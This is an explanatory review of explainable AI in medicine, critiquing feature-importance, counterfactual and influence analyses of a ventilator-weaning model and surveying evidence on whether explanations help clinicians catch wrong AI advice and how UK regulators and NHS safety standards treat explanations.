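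Jia, Habli and colleagues noticed that the spontaneous breathing rate of the 78-year-old woman in their example scored 0 because its value was 0, and they concluded that the feature was unimportant in her case. But one of her counterfactuals raised that rate from 0 to 24. They did not report what happened to the prediction if the rate was set back to 0, so the paper doesn't show whether the rate mattered.

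The choice of reference is also questionable, because a reference should represent an uninformative input, like a blank image. The reference here is a patient with the lowest recorded blood pressure, heart rate and oxygen level. Such a patient would be desperately ill, yet the network's output of 0.13 means the patient is ready to come off the ventilator. A different reference, such as an average patient, could produce a different ranking.

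This affects how much the low scores for gender and ethnicity can show. If the team coded gender as 0 and 1, everyone coded 0 would automatically score zero. The published averages can also be positive or negative, so a feature that raises some predictions and lowers others could average out near zero. In 2021, Jia and colleagues wrote that the low scores showed that the model "does not rely on sensitive attributes". The Royal Society article's caution that such scores do not show a model is less biased is easier to defend. Even a network that does not use the gender input could get some of the same information from body weight, which is also an input. The method can still give such features higher scores, though, as it did for age and gender in the plain deep network.

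Choosing a more popular method would not remove these difficulties. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that SHAP, which many people consider the gold standard for explaining individual predictions, assumes features contribute independently and can give unstable explanations for patients near the point where the prediction changes. In the ventilator data, several features are different measurements of airway pressure and are unlikely to be independent.

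Bilodeau and colleagues had already proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that a broad class of methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how a model behaves. They recommended deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model directly. The York team did this once, when they restored the woman's arterial oxygen pressure and found that the output barely changed, but they could have done the same for every feature and many more patients.

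#### The counterfactual examples

The counterfactual table is weak evidence that the prediction is robust, even if the model outputs in it are correct. The argument for robustness is that at least five features had to change, but DiCE searches for nearby alternatives and does not prove that it has found the nearest. Five is only the smallest number of changes in the three examples it produced, and fewer changes might also alter the prediction.

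One of the examples changed nine features, but the team's own test shows that eight were enough, because the prediction stayed reversed after they restored the oxygen pressure to its original value. To show that no smaller change could reverse a prediction, they would need the mathematical proof methods that they recommend elsewhere in the 2022 paper. They would also need to measure the size of a change by straight-line distance, as they propose, instead of by the number of changed features.

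#### The influential records

The influence-function formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Neural networks often do not meet these conditions, so the estimates may differ from the results of retraining.

The choice of test patient is a bigger problem. Jia and colleagues picked a case that only the network trained without records of failed extubations got right, so unsurprisingly some of those records looked harmful. The networks differed only slightly in overall accuracy, so the same records probably helped with other patients.

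Finding three failed extubations among the 15 most harmful records is weak evidence too. If the team added all 249 patients with failed extubations to the 1,839 in the training set, those patients made up about 12% of the enlarged set. If they also supplied about 12% of the records, a random draw of 15 records would include three or more from them about a quarter of the time. The clinical reason for leaving these patients out may still be sound, but the influence analysis adds little support for it.

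### Interpretability in a later York paper

Habli has since worked on safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) mentions interpretability only briefly, as one possible source of qualitative evidence when developers assess risks. It cites work by Sharkey and others on mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside a network. This is a different kind of evidence from a feature ranking, which scores a model's inputs.

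Feakins and colleagues also suggest that managers consider the risks of a new design before anyone builds it. One of their examples is a model that performs better but whose written reasoning is harder for people to follow.

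## Explanations for clinicians once a system is in use

Jia and colleagues focus on the decision to deploy a model and are briefer and more tentative about what happens afterwards. They think assurance should continue throughout a system's life, because feedback from the ward can show whether the assumptions made before deployment were right. Clinicians also need something more specific than a safety case, because even if a model is acceptable in general, a doctor still has to decide whether to act on its prediction for a particular patient.

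Jia and colleagues suggest three sorts of explanation that might help:

- Local feature importance would let a clinician check the inputs that mattered most to this patient's prediction. Hospital staff do not measure blood gases every hour, for example, and Jia and colleagues filled the gaps in the ventilator data with the last reading. A prediction that relies heavily on an old reading deserves less confidence.
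- Counterfactual examples could help a clinician decide whether a proposed change in treatment is likely to work for this patient.
- Prototypes would let a clinician compare the patient with a similar typical record. Researchers have mostly tried prototypes on lay people, so nobody knows yet whether clinicians would benefit.

Nobody had used the ventilator model on patients, so these were only suggestions, and the authors called for more studies with users.

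### Who needs which explanation

McDermid and colleagues had already drawn up a table of who might want an explanation, why, and when. It also covers people such as car drivers, but these are the rows that matter most in a hospital:

| Who | Why | When | What needs explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Confidence in the system, compliance with the rules | Before deployment | The data and the whole model |
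| Company providing the system | Confidence, compliance, some improvement | Before deployment | The data and the whole model |
| Clinician | Confidence in a prediction, control over the decision, grounds for a challenge | At the time of the decision | The data, the whole model and the prediction |
| Patient | Grounds for a challenge | At the time of the decision | The patient's own data and the prediction |
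| Accident investigator | Clarity, compliance, improvement | After an incident | The data, the whole model and the prediction |

Clinicians have the most demanding requirements, because they need all three kinds of explanation while they are treating a patient. Speed is probably not the obstacle, because DeepLIFT took a minute or two on a modest computer to produce results for the ventilator networks, which is fast enough for hourly predictions.

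McDermid and colleagues think explanations could be most valuable when a clinician has information that the model lacks, such as a biopsy result. The ventilator model has no access to chest X-rays, which doctors consider when deciding whether to extubate. A doctor who sees which inputs most influenced the prediction can judge whether the X-ray should change the decision.

McDermid and colleagues also suggest using local explanations to keep a safety case up to date. The hospital would use them to review the system's most critical predictions, then revise its assumptions about the system and its confidence in it. They do not work out the details. For the ventilator model, the hospital might check whether the sedation score matters as much on a new ward as it did in the Boston data. If age became more important instead, somebody would have to find out why. The cause might be a fault in the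 model or a difference in the new ward's patients.

### Can a counterfactual guide treatment?

A counterfactual example doesn't show how to make the real patient more like the altered one.

Take the 78-year-old woman from the ventilator study. In the first altered version of her data, the model predicts that she is ready to come off the ventilator. The changes that produce this result mean very different things to a doctor:

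- Her arterial oxygen pressure falls from 124 to 108. This is a measurement, and nobody would lower it as a way of getting her ready.
- She has completed a spontaneous breathing trial. Staff can run the trial, but they cannot decide that she will pass it. Typing "completed" into her record would change the prediction and do nothing for her lungs.
- Her PEEP falls from 10 to 5. Doctors can change this setting, but in the training data they may often have lowered it *because* a patient was recovering. Lowering it for a patient who still needs the support could harm her while making the prediction look better.

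Feature scores have the same problem. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, point out that a score shows what contributed to a model's output but does not by itself identify an effective treatment. To know whether lowering PEEP helps, doctors need evidence of what happens to patients when it is lowered.

Jia and colleagues answer that the model does not recommend a course of action. The counterfactuals draw clinicians' attention to relevant information, and clinicians then make a plan from their own knowledge and experience. This answer is reasonable, but they do not always keep to it. In 2021 they wrote that counterfactuals help clinicians "to see what actions to take". In 2022 they suggested that counterfactuals could help a clinician judge a proposed treatment. That is a claim about cause and effect, and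 the ventilator study offers no evidence for it.

Counterfactuals still have some use under the narrower claim. The woman's record has no breathing trial result, and all three altered versions include a successful trial. A doctor who noticed this might decide to run a trial, which would be sensible and is one of the things the team wanted the model to prompt. The screen would also be more useful if it separated the settings staff can change from the measurements they can only observe.

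### Do explanations help clinicians catch wrong advice?

If a model is usually right, an explanation can raise clinicians' average accuracy just by persuading them to follow the model's advice more often. They would then also follow it more often when it is wrong, so researchers assessing safety need to look at those cases separately.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, ran a randomised experiment with 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan, which gave 2,020 assessments. A control group worked alone. The other three groups received advice from GPT-4, by now an old model, in one of three formats:

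- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification
- a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons

The group given step-by-step reasons was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the control group and 7.2 points higher than the group given a single diagnosis.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons help doctors to spot and correct the model's errors, but their figures for wrong advice do not show this. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the model's diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasons and 30.6% of the time with the single diagnosis. With the list of five, they gave the model's wrong first choice in 80.0% of such cases. These comparisons rest on few cases, because the model was wrong on only four of the 20 with step-by-step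 reasons and on five with the single diagnosis.

The accuracy of the advice also differed between the groups. GPT-4 was right 80% of the time when it gave step-by-step reasons and 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. The benefit of step-by-step reasons remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers kept only the cases where every format was right or every format was wrong, although they note that this excludes cases where the advice could have made more difference.

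*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another experiment. Written explanations increased appropriate reliance (following correct advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The gain therefore came from cases where the advice was right.

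This makes some of the more encouraging results harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes a study that deliberately mixed correct and incorrect recommendations. Clinicians did better overall with explanations, but the measure combined accepting correct recommendations with rejecting incorrect ones. The review also lists that study among three that found over-reliance or related biases.

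*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites contrary evidence from an experiment by Senoner and others, in which radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 points more accurate when the AI supplied heat maps than when it gave its output alone. The article says the maps helped them tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. It also argues that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's actual reasoning, since people also rely on human experts whose explanations do not match how they reached their judgements.

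*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an earlier study, by Jabbour and others, of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. When deliberately biased models gave them advice with explanations, their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. The drop combines the effects of the advice and the explanations, so it does not show that the explanations made things worse. The study is still evidence against relying on clinicians to notice a biased model from its explanations.

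The effect may also depend on the explanation's format and on the user. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises a study by Prinster and others in which radiologists were more accurate with local explanations based on features than with global ones based on prototypes. This slightly supports the York team's preference for feature importance. The paper also summarises a study by Gaube and others in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, while experts did not benefit significantly.

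*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a 2025 review, found that the factors that affected clinicians most consistently were whether the AI was correct and what they already thought of AI. Researchers had often studied explainability, but its effects were less consistent.

Explanations can improve decisions in some settings, but the evidence that they help clinicians catch wrong advice is weak. Most of it comes from doctors reading scans and may not apply to hourly predictions in intensive care. Stan and colleagues recommend comparing people with and without explanations while keeping the AI's predictions the same, and measuring error detection, time and workload. For the ventilator model, researchers could include patients it wrongly classifies as ready to come off the machine, and test whether clinicians who receive explanations keep more of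 them on it.

### When a language model gives its own reasons

Clinical language models can explain their answers in ordinary prose, but a medically sensible explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, warns that written rationales can make a system seem more interpretable than it is. Stan and colleagues add that clinicians' high ratings of a model's reasoning are not evidence that the reasoning is faithful to the model's internal computation.

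One way to avoid this problem is to test the model's behaviour without relying on its stated reasons. Stan and colleagues describe work by Zhang and others, who gave language models findings from thyroid ultrasound scans once in words and once as numbers. The models often gave inconsistent results for the two versions. A doctor reading only one set of reasons would not have seen the inconsistency.

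Developers can also give clinicians information to check. OncoFlow, which suggests cancer treatments, uses one model to extract facts from a patient's records and another to match them to treatments. It displays the steps behind each suggestion. A doctor can compare the extracted facts with the record, whether or not the displayed steps describe the model's computation. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* reports that participants who discussed OncoFlow also wanted such systems to show what information was missing. For instance, the record may not include a patient's preferences and social circumstances.

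### Explanations in NHS safety work

In England, health technology for the National Health Service must meet two clinical safety standards. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy their products. Both require a hazard log, a clinical safety case and monitoring after deployment, but they date from 2013 and contain no guidance on documenting a model's reasoning.

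Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, proposes adding explanations to the documents that these standards already require. There are five checkpoints:

1. When identifying hazards, the team uses global feature importance to look for bias and worrying dependencies, and records them in the hazard log.
2. During validation, local explanations show whether individual predictions fit clinical expectations.
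3. During clinical evaluation, clinicians test whether they can understand and use the explanations.
4. Before release, the safety case brings the findings together and links them to the remaining risks.
5. After release, the team checks whether the explanations change over time.

Gigiu illustrates this with a simulated model that warns of sepsis. SHAP scores show that it gives too much weight to age and white blood cell count, and too little to lactate and breathing rate. It might therefore miss patients with unusual symptoms, so the team logs a hazard, adds data and retrains the model. The new scores look more balanced, and clinicians review examples.

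The fifth checkpoint is a practical version of what McDermid and colleagues suggested for keeping a safety case current. Nobody has tested the framework in a live NHS setting, and a simulated example cannot show that it would catch real hazards. The team would also have to count missed patients, because more balanced scores would not prove that the retrained model misses fewer of them. Gigiu accepts that SHAP scores can vary with how they are calculated, and wants explanations to support performance and safety tests without replacing them.

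The framework would also depend on hospitals following the existing standards. In August 2026, BMJ Group reported that researchers wanted a body to regulate compliance with these standards and had suggested the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England.

### Current expectations of regulators

In 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) jointly published guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. One concerns the performance of the clinician and the AI as a team, which the experiments above were meant to measure. Another is that users should get clear, essential information suited to their needs, including notice of updates. Neither principle requires a particular explanation method such as SHAP or DeepLIFT.

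BS/AAMI 34971, a British and American standard from 2023, is more specific and recommends that explanations include the weight of each feature where possible. If a system is too opaque to explain fully, the manufacturer should justify this and add suitable safeguards.

The MHRA held its workshop on explainability in March 2025. Participants wanted the agency to develop separate criteria for different groups of users. They warned that too much detail can overwhelm people and too little can lead to blind trust, and they wanted developers to test explanations carefully with the people who will use them. The workshop report, which is not formal policy, also repeats a conclusion from earlier MHRA work that called it a myth that interpretability must reduce accuracy. This conclusion is closer to Rudin's view than to the York team's.

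The UK rules may soon change. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body that the MHRA set up to advise the government, published its final report on September 10, 2026. According to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026), the report recommends introducing new AI tools in stages, monitoring them continuously and giving the MHRA stronger enforcement powers. Continuous monitoring can reveal that a system is failing even if nobody can explain its predictions.

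The law on clinicians' responsibility is less settled. McDermid and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it was unclear whether a doctor who failed to scrutinise a prediction would breach the legal duty of care. The Commission has discussed clinicians' liability, and *AI in healthcare*, a 2026 briefing by the law firm Browne Jacobson, reported that a UK legal taskforce was about to publish a statement on liability for harm caused by AI. AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, so responsibility has to fall on people or organisations. If courts treat an explanation as a chance to catch a mistake, clinicians could be blamed for errors that explanations may do little to help them notice.
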